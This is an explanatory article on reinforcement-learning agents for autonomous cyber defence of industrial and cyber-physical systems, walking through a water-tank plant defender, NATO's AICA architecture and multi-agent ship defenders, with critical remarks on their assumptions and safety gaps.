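# Autonomous cyber defence with learning agents for cyber-physical systems: what the published frameworks assume and where they fail

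## What autonomous cyber defence is and why physical systems make it harder

In autonomous cyber defence, software protects a computer network by choosing and carrying out its own responses to an intrusion, without a person ordering each step. The network may serve an office or belong to a cyber-physical system, in which computers and networks sense and control physical equipment, as in a waterworks, a power station or a ship. In most of the recent research, the software learns how to respond through reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training by trial and error.

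Autonomous cyber defence has no agreed definition. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, interviewed government and industry experts for a joint study with Britain's Alan Turing Institute and found that the term meant "markedly different things to different people". The study's working definition covers work from hardening a network before an attack to recovering it afterwards, all "without direct human tasking". Published learning agents attempt less, mostly deciding what to do once an intruder may already be inside.

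### Detection, response and the playbook

Detection means noticing that an intruder is present. Response is the action a person or program then takes, such as cutting a machine off from the network, ending a malicious process, cancelling a stolen password, or wiping a machine and restoring it from a clean copy. According to CSET, most efforts to bring AI into cyber defence have gone into detecting attacks, and people still choose the response. This matters because an attack can keep doing damage after defenders know how to detect it. Russia released HermeticWiper, a destructive program, against Ukraine on the eve of the February 2022 invasion. Engineers analysed it within hours and supplied the signatures that identify it, but it was still disabling computers in Ukraine at least a month into the war.

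Some responses to security events are already automated, usually with a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform. It draws on a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which gathers logs from across the network and raises alerts. The SOAR platform applies playbooks, which the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) defines as predefined sets of actions for specific security events. For example, when a certain alert arrives, the platform quarantines the machine, blocks the traffic or revokes the credentials. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) point out in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that such playbooks already isolate and wipe machines in production with no person in the loop.

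Neither automatic response nor its main hazard is new. A badly configured security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform can misclassify normal behaviour as an attack and cut off a service people need. The Australian Signals Directorate considers SOAR usually unsuitable for organisations that lack an experienced security team or an established security information and event management (SIEM) system.

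A learning defender would take over the mapping from alerts to actions, which experts now write by hand. It need not take over detection as well. In *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) argue that an agent should work from the alerts of existing tools, because an agent given raw logs has to relearn what those tools already do. Learning is attractive because a rule that fires on one signature doesn't account for context. An intrusion unfolds over many events, most alerts are noise, and whether to wipe a machine now depends on what the intruder could reach next and what the wipe would interrupt.

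*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) claims that reinforcement learning agents learn from interaction alone and so do not rely on prior human knowledge, whose assumptions attackers often exploit. That seems too strong, because people still design the simulated network, the actions available to the agent and the scoring, and most of the paper is advice on how to do this well.

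### The layers of an industrial network

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and control industrial processes, as opposed to office IT. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, also applies the term to transport and building automation.

Most cyber-physical systems have a control loop at their lowest level. A sensor measures something physical, such as the water level in a tank. A controller compares the measurement with a target and sends a command to an actuator (a pump, valve, motor or circuit breaker), which changes what the sensor measures. The loop repeats for as long as the process runs, at intervals from milliseconds to minutes. In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that drives the actuators directly.

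Above the loop sit machines for people. Engineers often arrange the whole in levels, following a scheme by the name of the Purdue model. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, who trained a defender for a small plant with two water tanks, divide their network into four layers:

- The enterprise layer holds office computers.
- The supervisory layer holds human-machine interfaces, the screens on which operators watch the process and change its settings, and the workstations that engineers use to configure and maintain it.
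- The control layer holds the PLCs.
- The physical layer is the equipment itself, here the tanks.

NIST recommends firewalls that let each level of the network communicate only with adjacent levels. An intruder who starts from an office computer in such a network has to take over a device at the supervisory level before reaching a PLC, and this delay gives the defender a chance to stop the attack.

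The separation used to be much stronger because OT ran on specialised hardware with its own protocols and no outside connections. Much of it now uses standard computers and operating systems and is linked to the corporate network for monitoring and remote maintenance. Attackers have reached the bottom layers. In December 2015, intruders remotely operated breakers at more than 50 Ukrainian substations and cut power to customers. NIST lists this as the first known cyberattack on a power grid. In 2017, the TRITON malware tampered with the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The safety system shut the process down when its redundant processors detected a mismatch in their code. In December 2025, attackers struck Poland's energy sector purely to cause destruction. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that a second combined heat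 and power plant had been among the targets.

### What a response does to a running process

Restarting a suspicious machine on an office network is a precaution that interrupts someone's work for about ten minutes. In operational technology (OT), the same restart may be unacceptable because the process has to keep running and operators often plan outages days or weeks ahead. Office security programmes typically put the confidentiality of information first, while OT programmes put safety first, then availability, and confidentiality last.

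Two accidents in NIST's catalogue show how rebooting a computer can have physical consequences. In 2008, a software update was installed on a single Windows computer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. The restart reset data on the control system, and the safety systems registered the missing data as a drop in the cooling-water reservoirs. The plant went into an emergency shutdown for 48 hours. At NASA, a security patch and the accompanying reboot stopped a large engineering oven, which led to a fire that destroyed spacecraft hardware. The reboot also interfered with the alarm, so nobody discovered the fire for three and a half hours.

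Neither accident involved an attacker or an autonomous defender. But restoring or resetting a machine is a standard action for such defenders. In Le and Stadler's work, a defender's reset reboots a machine, renews its credentials and changes its network address, which they acknowledge can temporarily disrupt operations.

Old equipment further limits how a defender can respond. Office computers last three to five years, but OT components last about 10 to 15 and whole systems can last more than 20, by which time the vendor may have stopped issuing patches. Many devices lack the memory for security software, and antivirus programs may not exist for a PLC. Even scanning can be risky. During a routine scan of one live control network, a nine-foot robotic arm on standby swung through 180 degrees. A defender that can freely scan, patch and reinstall software on an office network may have very few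 safe actions on the devices that matter most.

Pumping stations and substations are often remote and have no permanent staff. NIST suggests that such sites may need a built-in means of remote shutdown or disconnection to limit the damage until someone arrives. A fast automatic response would help most at these unstaffed sites, but a wrong response would also take longest to correct there.

Physical systems offer a defender one advantage, which is that their network traffic is more repetitive than an office's. The same controllers exchange the same kinds of message all day, so unusual traffic should stand out. However, Le and Stadler found their traffic measurements hard to interpret because normal operation of the process changes the same counts that an attack does.

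OT security guidelines leave response largely to human operators, according to Le and Stadler. NIST asks organisations to consider the effect on OT before deploying automated blocking. It suggests that some place the blocking at the boundary with the office network, where a mistaken block is less likely to disturb the process.

### Reinforcement learning in outline

An RL agent acts repeatedly in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to raise a numerical score. The *state* is the full condition of the environment at one moment, such as which machines the intruder holds and whether the pumps are working. The *action* is what the agent does next, which may be nothing. After each action, the agent receives a *reward*, a number that is negative for a penalty. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps the agent's observations to actions, and training changes the policy so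 that the agent earns more reward over time. An *episode* is one run from a starting state until a fixed number of steps has passed or some condition is met, such as a win for one side.

Hicks and colleagues give an example of the scoring: −2 when the attacker compromises a machine, −1 for restoring one, and +0.1 for leaving everything alone. Suppose the −2 recurs at every step while the intruder stays, and that a restore always works. Restoring then scores 1.1 points less than waiting, but avoids a loss of 2 points a step if the machine was compromised. An agent that looks one step ahead should restore when the probability of compromise exceeds 55 per cent. If it looks ten steps ahead, and the alternative is to leave the machine alone throughout, the threshold falls to 5.5 per cent. No one states this threshold explicitly; it follows from the scores and the time horizon. In a plant, the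 one-point penalty for a restore must also account for whatever the equipment does while its controller is off.

Researchers usually formalise such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which is the tuple

*M* = (*S*, *A*, *P*, *R*, γ).

Here *S* is the set of states and *A* the set of actions. *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. *R* is the set of possible rewards, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent looks for the policy π(*a* | *s*) with the highest expected value of

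*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ₊₁ + γ*r*ₜ₊₂ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₃ + …

so that at γ = 0.9 a penalty loses a tenth of its weight with each step of delay. The word "Markov" carries an assumption: what happens next depends only on the present state and action, and the earlier history adds nothing.

An MDP also assumes that the agent can see the state. A network defender cannot, since intruders hide. The partially observable version, the POMDP, adds a set Ω of possible observations and a function *O*(*o* | *s*, *a*), the probability of observing *o* in state *s* after action *a*:

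(*S*, *A*, *P*, *R*, Ω, *O*, γ).

The agent's observations can contain very little information. In some simulators, the agent gets only one bit per machine, showing whether a detector has flagged it. One way to handle this is to maintain a *belief*, a probability distribution over the hidden states that the agent updates with each observation.

Simulators for this work have up to three roles: a blue agent that defends, a red agent that attacks and, in some simulators, green agents that represent ordinary users. Hicks and colleagues warn that without green agents, a defender may learn to stop attacks in ways that also disrupt normal traffic. The attacker is usually a fixed script. Mathematically, everything except the defender is part of the environment, so the attacker's behaviour is part of *P*. A policy that is optimal for one *P* is optimal against that attacker, but the theory gives no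 guarantee against another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Palmer, Parry and colleagues, 2023) describes an alternative, the Markov game, which gives each side its own actions and rewards.

Learning agents are trained in simulators because training involves so many failures. Oesch and colleagues explain that current algorithms need thousands of rounds, sometimes millions, each starting from a freshly reset network. No working network could go through that, and at a water plant some of the failures would cause floods.

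### How far the field has got

The CSET study found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use. Oesch and colleagues wrote in 2024 that such agents were "still not used in practice", and Palmer and colleagues called applying deep reinforcement learning (RL with neural networks) to the full problem an open challenge. The position looks much the same in November 2026, when Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production whose response policy came from RL. The three researchers can only report what they have come across, and a company or military using such a defender might well not disclose it, but their account agrees with the surveys they cite. Almost all the evidence that a learned defender could work comes from simulations, which imitate a network with abstract rules (as the public CAGE benchmarks do), and from small emulated testbeds, which run real software on virtual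 machines or containers.

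## How a learning defender works: a water-tank plant, step by step

Le and Stadler, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, publish nearly everything about their defender for the plant with two water tanks, including its states, costs, training settings and code. Readers can therefore trace how the defender gets from a network measurement to a reset, and check some of its behaviour by hand.

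### The plant and the intruder's path

Three hosts in the plant's supervisory layer matter to the defender: two human-machine interfaces and an engineering workstation. Each can monitor and control both tanks through two programmable logic controllers (PLCs), one per tank, so an intruder who takes over any one of the three hosts can reach the whole process.

Le and Stadler assume that the intruder already has a foothold in the office network, through a compromised computer or an insider's access. None of the defender's actions affect that foothold, so the defender can only keep pushing the intruder back out of the layers below.

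The model follows the intruder's progress on each host through five stages:

- Undiscovered: the intruder doesn't know the host exists.
- Discovered: the intruder has found it by scanning the supervisory network.
- Scanned: the intruder has probed this particular host for a way in.
- Exploited: the intruder has gained access.
- Inspected: the intruder has learned how the host controls the tanks.

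When the intruder scans the supervisory network once, every undiscovered host moves to the discovered stage. After that, the intruder advances one host by one stage at a time, and an attempt to exploit a host can fail. The intruder needs a host at the inspected stage to tamper with a tank. A direct attack takes five actions if the exploit works the first time, or two and a half minutes at 30 seconds per time step. A reset returns a host to the undiscovered stage from any other stage, so the intruder has to start again on that host.

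A tank has only two states in the model, working and corrupted. There is no water level.

### Six packet counts and seven responses

Every 30 seconds the defender receives six packet counts. One covers traffic between the subnets, three cover traffic between each supervisory host and the office network, and two cover traffic between each PLC and the supervisory layer. The defender doesn't receive packet contents or tank readings.

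Ordinary plant operation changes these counts too. In the emulated version, office computers use services on the supervisory hosts, the human-machine interfaces regularly read measurements from the PLCs, and a simulated engineer does maintenance at random times.

The defender then picks one of seven responses. It can do nothing, reset one of the three hosts, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything in the supervisory and control layers at once. A reset changes a component's address and credentials, which locks out the intruder but also cuts off legitimate machines until they receive the new address. After a PLC resets, for example, the human-machine interfaces and the workstation need its new address before they can supervise the tank again.

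### From packet counts to a belief

A single set of counts is weak evidence of how far an intruder has got, so the defender combines it with what it had already worked out to form a belief about the state of the plant. A state consists of the stage of each host, the condition of each tank and the attacker's latest action. There are 5³ combinations for the hosts, 2² for the tanks and 15 for the attacker's action (five choices of host target, including none and the whole subnet, times three choices of tank, including neither), which makes 7,500 states.

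After the defender takes action *a* and receives observation *o*, the new probability of state *s*′ is

*b*ₜ₊₁(*s*′) = (1/η) · *O*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) · Σₛ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*ₜ(*s*).

The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- *b*ₜ(*s*) is the old probability of state *s*.
- *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the plant moves from *s* to *s*′ when the defender takes action *a*. It includes the attacker's behaviour, so the defender needs a model of the attacker.
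- The sum runs over all the old states and gives a prediction of how likely *s*′ is before the new counts arrive.
- *O*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) is the probability of those counts if *s*′ is the true state. Le and Stadler estimated it, in simplified form, from traffic they recorded in the emulated plant.
- η is the total of these products over all states, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

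An example with invented numbers shows the two stages of the calculation. Suppose the defender believes a host is scanned with probability 0.8 and exploited with probability 0.2, and the intruder attempts an exploit that works half the time. The predicted probabilities are 0.4 for scanned and 0.6 for exploited. The defender then sees a burst of traffic that has probability 0.1 if the host is scanned and 0.3 if it is exploited. Multiplying these by the predicted probabilities gives 0.04 and 0.18. Dividing each product by their sum, η = 0.22, gives an updated belief of 0.18 for scanned and 0.82 for exploited.

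The belief replaces the record of past observations. As Lim, Becker and colleagues (2022) explain in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs*, an optimal decision in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) needs only the current belief, because the next state depends on the past only through the present state.

### What each state and response costs

Le and Stadler score the defender by costs, which it tries to keep low, instead of rewards. The cost of one time step is

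*C*ₜ = Σ (host costs) + Σ (tank costs) + (cost of the response),

with these values:

| State or response | Cost per step |
|---|---|
| Host undiscovered or discovered | 0 |
| Host scanned | 0.2 |
| Host exploited | 1.5 |
| Host inspected | 3.5 |
| Tank corrupted | 10 |
| Resetting one host | 2 |
| Resetting one tank process | 3 |
| Resetting everything | 12 |

The defender's objective is the lowest expected total over an episode of 100 steps, or 50 minutes of plant time.

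The simplest strategy in the study is a threshold rule that needs no training. For each host, it multiplies the probability of each stage by the cost of that stage and adds up the results. Take a host that is scanned with probability 0.1, exploited with probability 0.6 and inspected with probability 0.3. Its score is

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.97.

The penalty for resetting a host is 2, and the host's score does not exceed that, so the defender waits. If 0.05 of the probability moves from exploited to inspected, the score rises to 2.07 and the defender resets the host. A tank's score is ten times its probability of corruption, and the penalty for resetting a tank is 3, so the defender resets a tank only when that probability exceeds 0.3. The defender deals with tanks first and resets at most one component per step.

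The published numbers show a serious weakness in this rule. It looks only one step ahead, so it ignores the later losses from an intruder who stays. The rule leaves alone a host that is certainly exploited, which scores only 1.5, and resets one that is certainly inspected, which scores 3.5. But in the model the attacker and the defender move simultaneously, so an intruder on an inspected host can corrupt a tank during the same step in which the defender resets that host. Even with perfect knowledge of the plant, the rule would therefore act one step too late against a fast attacker. Resetting the host at the exploited stage would have carried the same 2-point penalty and prevented the damage.

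A threshold rule can be optimal. In *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping*, Hammar and Stadler (2021) studied a simpler problem, in which the defender decides only when to stop an intrusion. They proved that one optimal policy is to stop as soon as the probability of an intrusion exceeds a certain level. That level has to account for future losses, however, whereas the threshold in the water-tank study is just the penalty for the reset.

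A defender that looks ahead also values a full reset differently. A full reset carries a penalty of 12 points, more than one step with one corrupted tank, so a defender that considered only the current step would not choose it because of one corrupted tank alone. Suppose an intruder has corrupted one tank, holds one inspected host and tampers again at every opportunity. The defender can reset the tank now and the host in the next step, or reset everything at once. Both plans incur the same penalty for the plant's present state, so the comparison leaves it out. Under the first plan, resetting the tank adds 3 points. In the next step, the inspected host adds 3.5 and resetting it adds 2, but the intruder tampers once more, which adds at least 10 for a corrupted tank and 3 for another reset. The total is at least 21.5 points. The full reset stops the tampering and clears the host in a single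 step, for 12 points.

### Approximating the belief with 500 samples

The exact update compares every old state with every new one, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of states. With 7,500 states, each update takes about 56 million products. Each training run has 5 million steps, with an update at every step.

Le and Stadler call the exact update computationally infeasible, which is probably too strong for this plant. Most of the products are zero, since only a handful of states can follow from any one state, and a program that skipped the zeros would have far less to compute. Finding an exactly optimal policy is much harder, because the policy has to give an action for every possible belief, and a belief here is a list of 7,500 probabilities that can vary continuously. Each added machine also multiplies the number of states. The model in Le and Stadler (2025),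 *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, which introduced their method on a public benchmark with 11 hosts, has about 10³⁹ states, too many for any computer to list.

Their solution is a particle filter. It represents the belief by a collection of sampled states, or particles, and the probability of a state is the share of particles in that state. If 300 of 500 particles have the workstation exploited, the estimated probability is 0.6. The 2025 version updates the collection as follows:

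1. Pick one of the old particles at random and set a simulator to that state.
2. Run the defender's last action and the attacker's move in the simulator, which produces a new state and a simulated observation.
3. Keep the new state if the simulated observation matches the real one, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat until the collection is full.

Exact matching is practical in the benchmark because each host produces one of only six possible observations. In the plant, six simulated packet counts would hardly ever all match the measured ones exactly. Lim and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to weight every particle by how well it fits the observation, rather than discard those that don't match exactly. The filter then copies particles with large weights and drops those with very small ones. Le and Stadler don't specify how their plant defender compares simulated counts with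 measured ones.

The plant defender approximates its belief with 500 particles, though neither of the following results shows that 500 is enough for this plant. *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (2025), which applies the same kind of filter to network security, notes that the estimate converges to the true belief as the number of particles grows. Lim and colleagues proved a stronger result for weighted particles. With enough of them, planning on the sampled belief gives nearly the same values as planning on the true one, with high probability, and the rate of convergence does not depend directly on the number of states.

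In the threshold example, if 500 independent samples are used to estimate the belief, the score of 1.97 has a standard error of about 0.05. About one estimate in four would then land above the threshold of 2 and trigger a reset. This matters little when the two choices are almost equally good. Rare states are a bigger concern, because a state with a true probability of one in a thousand would be missing from a set of 500 samples about 60 per cent of the time.

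A list of 7,500 probabilities would also be an unwieldy input for a neural network. In the 2025 version, the policy received one particle drawn at random, so it had no measure of how uncertain the belief was. The same particle could come from a belief that gave it a probability of 99 per cent or from one that was barely better than a guess. The plant defender instead gives the policy a separate set of probabilities for each part of the state (each host, each tank and the attacker's last action), which makes 34 numbers by the paper's definitions.

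This summary preserves the uncertainty about each component but loses the correlations between components. Suppose the intruder has compromised exactly one of two hosts, and either is equally likely. Each host then has a 0.5 probability of being compromised. Each probability could also be 0.5 if the hosts were independent, but then there would be a one-in-four chance that both were compromised. The policy receives the same host probabilities in both cases, although the best response might differ.

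### Training the policy

Le and Stadler train the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*). They call the combination of particle filter and PPO BF-PPO, short for belief filter PPO. In each of 500 training rounds, they run the current policy in a simulator for 100 episodes of 100 steps each, and PPO then adjusts the policy to make the choices that turned out well more likely.

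To judge whether a choice turned out well, PPO trains a second function, the critic *V*, which estimates the total future reward from the current situation. Reward here is simply cost with a minus sign. After each step, the algorithm computes

δₜ = *r*ₜ₊₁ + γ*V*(*b*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*b*ₜ),

the difference between what the critic expected and what it expects now, including the reward just received. Suppose, with invented figures, that the critic expected future costs of 60, so *V* = −60. The defender resets an exploited host, which costs 3.5 in that step (1.5 for the host's state and 2 for the reset), and the critic now expects future costs of 54. With γ at 0.99, δ is −3.5 − 53.46 + 60, or about 3. The reset paid off even though it was expensive in the short run, which is just what the threshold rule misses.

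PPO then adds this difference to those of later steps, giving each later one less weight. The sum is the *advantage* *Â* of the choice, and it is positive if the choice did better than expected.

The adjustment itself needs some restraint. One batch of episodes contains a good deal of luck, and a large change on the strength of it can ruin a policy that was working. PPO compares the new probability of each choice with the old one, through the ratio ρ = π_new(*a* | *b*) / π_old(*a* | *b*), and maximises the average of

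min( ρ*Â*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *Â* ).

The clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is 0.2 in the plant study. If the old policy chose a reset with probability 0.10 and the reset had a positive advantage, the score stops improving once its probability reaches 0.12. If the advantage was negative, the score stops improving once the probability falls to 0.08. The score uses the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, so changes that lower it still count in full. For example, if a good choice has become less likely, the full penalty pushes its probability back up.

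Schulman and colleagues tested the effect on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The version with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without a limit on the changes, the average was −0.39, worse than random, mainly because of a very bad result on one task.

The plant policy is small, with two hidden layers of 128 units, and training took about an hour on an Apple laptop processor. One training run has 5 million steps, which would take almost five years at the plant's real pace of 30 seconds per step.

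### How the trained defender did

Le and Stadler used three scripted attackers for training and testing. The Opportunistic attacker takes the shortest path to a tank. The Explorative attacker scans and inspects hosts to learn about the network before it tampers with anything. The Adaptive attacker avoids components that the defender has recently reset and switches to another route where it can. All three follow rules fixed in advance, so even the Adaptive attacker does not learn the weaknesses of a particular defender.

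They compared BF-PPO with two agents that receive the raw packet counts and no belief. One receives counts from the latest interval only, and the other from the latest four. They also compared it with the threshold rule and with an idealised PPO agent that receives the true state of the plant and the attacker's actions. The idealised agent's performance indicates roughly how well a PPO defender could do if nothing were hidden.

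In simulation, BF-PPO reached lower costs than both raw-count agents against all three attackers, and reached them sooner. It also beat the threshold rule every time and came close to the agent with full visibility. Le and Stadler then ran the learned policies in the emulated plant. Each pairing of policy and attacker ran for 20 episodes of 100 steps, which took about 17 hours. The policies ranked in the same order, with BF-PPO again ahead of the raw-count agents and close to the agent with full visibility. Its costs were higher than in simulation, which Le and Stadler had expected because they optimised the policy for a simulator that only approximates the emulated network.

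It is hard to tell how large a difference "close" describes, because Le and Stadler publish the results as plots, with no table of scores, and the training curves show the natural logarithm of the cost. On that scale, a gap of 0.1 means a difference of about 10 per cent in cost, whether the costs are large or small.

The comparison with the raw-count agents also measures more than the benefit of remembering the past, because BF-PPO's filter contains a model of how attacks progress and what resets do, while the raw-count agents have to learn these things by trial and error. As Le and Stadler describe them, those agents don't receive a record of their own recent resets. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, an article for the trade site Help Net Security, identifies the best agent's reliance on a model of its attacker as the catch in the result.

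Surprisingly, the agent with four intervals of history tended to do worse than the agent with one. The four intervals include the latest one, so an ideal learner could ignore the other three and do at least as well, which means the problem must lie in the learning. Le and Stadler suggest that the extra history raised the number of inputs from 6 to 24 without adding enough information to improve performance. *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability* (François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues, 2017) analyses this trade-off. A longer history can carry more information about the hidden state, but it also enlarges the set of policies to search and makes it easier to fit chance patterns in the data. The analysis assumes a fixed set of data, so it applies only loosely to the plant agents, which could generate new episodes throughout training.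 Two minutes of packet counts may also be too short to help much, since an intruder can gain access to a host and then leave it inactive for longer.

The threshold rule is missing from the emulation results. This is unfortunate because the rule also uses a belief, so comparing it with BF-PPO shows how much the learned policy adds beyond the belief itself. In simulation, BF-PPO outperformed the rule in every case, but the rule was a weak baseline because it ignores every step after the current one. A rule with better-chosen thresholds might have come closer to BF-PPO. Pogorelec notes that a console showing operators the probability that an intruder has exploited each host would not need reinforcement learning.

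The method also did well on a second problem, the CAGE-2 benchmark, where scores are negative and those nearer zero are better. The 2025 paper by Le and Stadler compares the earlier version of BF-PPO with CARDIFF, the top entry on the benchmark's leaderboard. Over 100 steps against an attacker that explores the network, BF-PPO averaged −11.56 and CARDIFF −16.6. Against an attacker that heads straight for its target, they averaged −12.82 and −13.76, a small difference compared with the variation between episodes. Both attackers also follow fixed strategies, and the filter had access to the benchmark's own simulator.

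### The limits that Le and Stadler state

Le and Stadler acknowledge that their model simplifies a real plant. The attacker and the defender act simultaneously at fixed intervals, and every action takes effect immediately. In a real plant, actions overlap, vary in duration and have delayed effects. A reset in the model finishes by the next 30-second step, which is optimistic for a machine that has to reboot and reconnect. The states are also coarse, and dividing them more finely would make training require more computation.

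The model is valid only for this plant, this configuration and these types of attack. Le and Stadler did not study whether it generalises to others. For instance, the trained network has no input or output for a fourth supervisory host, which would change the plant's set of states and responses.

The most important omission for a physical system is operational safety, which Le and Stadler leave to future work. The defender loses 3 points for resetting a tank process, whatever the tank is doing, and no rule forbids a dangerous reset. The model does not include the water level, so the policy cannot distinguish a half-empty tank from one about to overflow. They plan to test the approach on an industrial testbed with a partner company and add safety constraints there.

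## Other published designs: ships, vehicles and networks with several defenders

A single defender, like the one in the water-tank plant, can work for a small network. A warship or a convoy of trucks has more equipment, spread over separate modules, and may have no reliable link to outside help. Designs for such systems usually divide the work among the parts of one agent or among several agents.

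### The AICA blueprint

In 2016, NATO set up a research group to design a defender for military vehicles. *Initial Reference Architecture of an Intelligent Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Mancini and colleagues, 2018) describes the result, the autonomous intelligent cyber-defence agent (AICA). A second release followed in 2019. AICA is a reference architecture, a plan of the parts such an agent needs and how they connect, rather than a working program.

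The argument for autonomy is that analysts elsewhere can't step in when an enemy jams the radio or the vehicle has to keep radio silence, and the crew has neither the time nor the skills to take over. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, extends the argument to self-driving cars and industrial robots. He assumes that malware is already on board and has cut or faked the link to the outside.

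AICA has five main functions:

- Sensing and world state identification: the agent collects data from the vehicle and from itself, and compares them with known patterns to spot a problem.
- Planning and action selection: one component proposes plans and another picks one.
- Action execution: the agent carries out the plan, checks whether each step worked and what else it changed, and adjusts.
- Collaboration and negotiation: the agent consults other agents, a command centre or a human operator when it can reach them.
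- Learning: the agent uses its experience to improve the other functions.

The agent plans with one function, *f*ₐ(*s*), that gives the actions feasible in state *s*, and another, *f*_w(*s*, *a*), that gives the states that could follow action *a*. Applying them in turn produces a tree of possible futures. In one of the report's examples, a vehicle is in combat, a system file has changed and an unfamiliar radio transmission has appeared. The agent could do nothing, shut down one radio or shut down the whole computer. Looking one step ahead, it predicts that shutting down that radio may cause a weapon system to malfunction.

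With ten options at each step, such a tree contains a million sequences of six actions, so the planner has to discard most branches early. The selector compares the predicted states with the agent's goals, such as protecting the crew or completing the mission. In an emergency, it takes one of the first plans available. The selector then carries out only the first action of the chosen plan, and planning resumes from the actual resulting state.

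A policy like the one in the water-tank plant accounts for future consequences during training, and afterwards maps each belief directly to a response. With a separate planner, engineers can inspect the predicted consequences of an action and forbid it before it happens. But the planner needs *f*_w, a model of what every action does to the vehicle. In their chapter on learning, Kott and colleagues call it "extremely unlikely" that anyone could build a sufficiently complete model of this kind for a computer network. They suggest Q-learning, a form of RL that estimates the value of each action from experience and needs no such model. This suggestion does not fit the report's planner, which depends on one.

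An appendix to the 2019 release considers replacing planning and selection with a single RL black box, like the network that learned to play Atari games from screen images. It gives three reasons to doubt that this approach would carry over to cyber defence: there was no simulator to train on, a defender has many more possible actions than an Atari player, and the opponent is stronger than in those games.

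The lack of simulators is much less of a problem now, and the learning defenders in the rest of this section use trained networks to choose their responses. However, their designers mostly dealt with the other two objections by shrinking the problem to a handful of responses and a scripted attacker, so good results under those conditions don't resolve the doubt.

The 2019 release of AICA also requires that the agent can observe all relevant communications traffic, and can observe and influence every computing element it protects, including those inside sensors and actuators. These requirements are hard to meet on old industrial equipment. The agent leaves the detection of abnormal physical behaviour to other systems on the vehicle. The expected opponent is malware that treats the agent as probably present and tries to destroy it, so the agent has to hide. The attackers in the ship and vehicle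 simulations below never attack the defender itself.

Several agents could share a vehicle. Theron, Kott and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems*, distinguish swarms, in which agents coordinate as equals, from cohorts, which have a chain of command. A master agent is a single point of failure. A swarm can keep working if the enemy disables one agent, but its agents are harder to coordinate, and their messages may reveal them to the malware. Kott and colleagues leave the choice open. Their 2019 roadmap allowed eight or nine years for development and put cooperation between agents in the last phase.

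### Two defenders on a ship

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security*, Wilson, Menzies and colleagues (2024) trained defenders for a ship's integrated platform management system, the network through which the crew monitors and controls the machinery. Their simulator, IPMSRL, includes the propulsion system and the chilled-water plants. The attacker can infect consoles, local panels, programmable logic controllers and network switches on its way to the critical nodes, which represent the machinery.

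The attacker follows a partly random script. It starts on one non-critical node, advances through stages taken from a public catalogue of attacks on industrial systems, and spreads to neighbouring nodes. Depending on the settings, it heads straight for the critical nodes, wanders at random or mixes the two. Each infected node acts independently, so an infection that the defenders catch late is very hard to clear.

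Two defenders protect the ship, each with its own view of the network. An alert tells them how far an infection had progressed at that moment, and they get no update unless another alert arrives. A defender can also discover a node's true condition by acting on it, but it doesn't share this knowledge with the other defender. Each has four responses:

- Contain: stop the infection from spreading out of a node, which also takes the node out of operation.
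- Eradicate: remove the infection.
- Recover: return the node to operation.
- Wait.

On critical nodes, only recovering and waiting are available. Responses can take longer to complete when an infection is more advanced.

The defenders never exchange messages, so any coordination has to come from training. Wilson and colleagues compared two versions of PPO, the algorithm used for the water-tank defender. In one version, each defender had its own critic to estimate future reward; in the other, they shared a critic but kept separate policies. The critic is used only in training, so sharing one can help the defenders coordinate without a link between them at sea. With a win scored as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, the pair with the shared critic reached an average of 1 after 800,000 training steps, while the pair with separate critics had reached 0.966 after a million.

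The British defence programme that funded the work also reported that one defender came to specialise in containment and the other in eradication, though nobody had assigned these roles. A lone defender rarely won. This supports using two defenders, but part of their advantage may be that they can take twice as many actions in the same time, since each defender acts at every step.

Wilson and colleagues then varied the probability that an alert reaches the defenders. The last column below, calculated from their averages, shows what the win rate would be if every episode the defenders did not win were a draw.

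| Probability that an alert arrives | Average outcome | Average length in steps | Lowest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.496 | 50.0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.546 | 43.5 | 9.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.791 | 23.0 | 58.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.977 | 5.8 | 95.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 99.2% |
| 1 | 0.9995 | 3.3 | 99.9% |

Wilson and colleagues state that the defenders won more than 97.5 per cent of episodes when three-quarters of alerts arrived. That figure is based on the average outcome, which counts a draw as half a win, so the true win rate could be as low as 95.4 per cent, which is still high.

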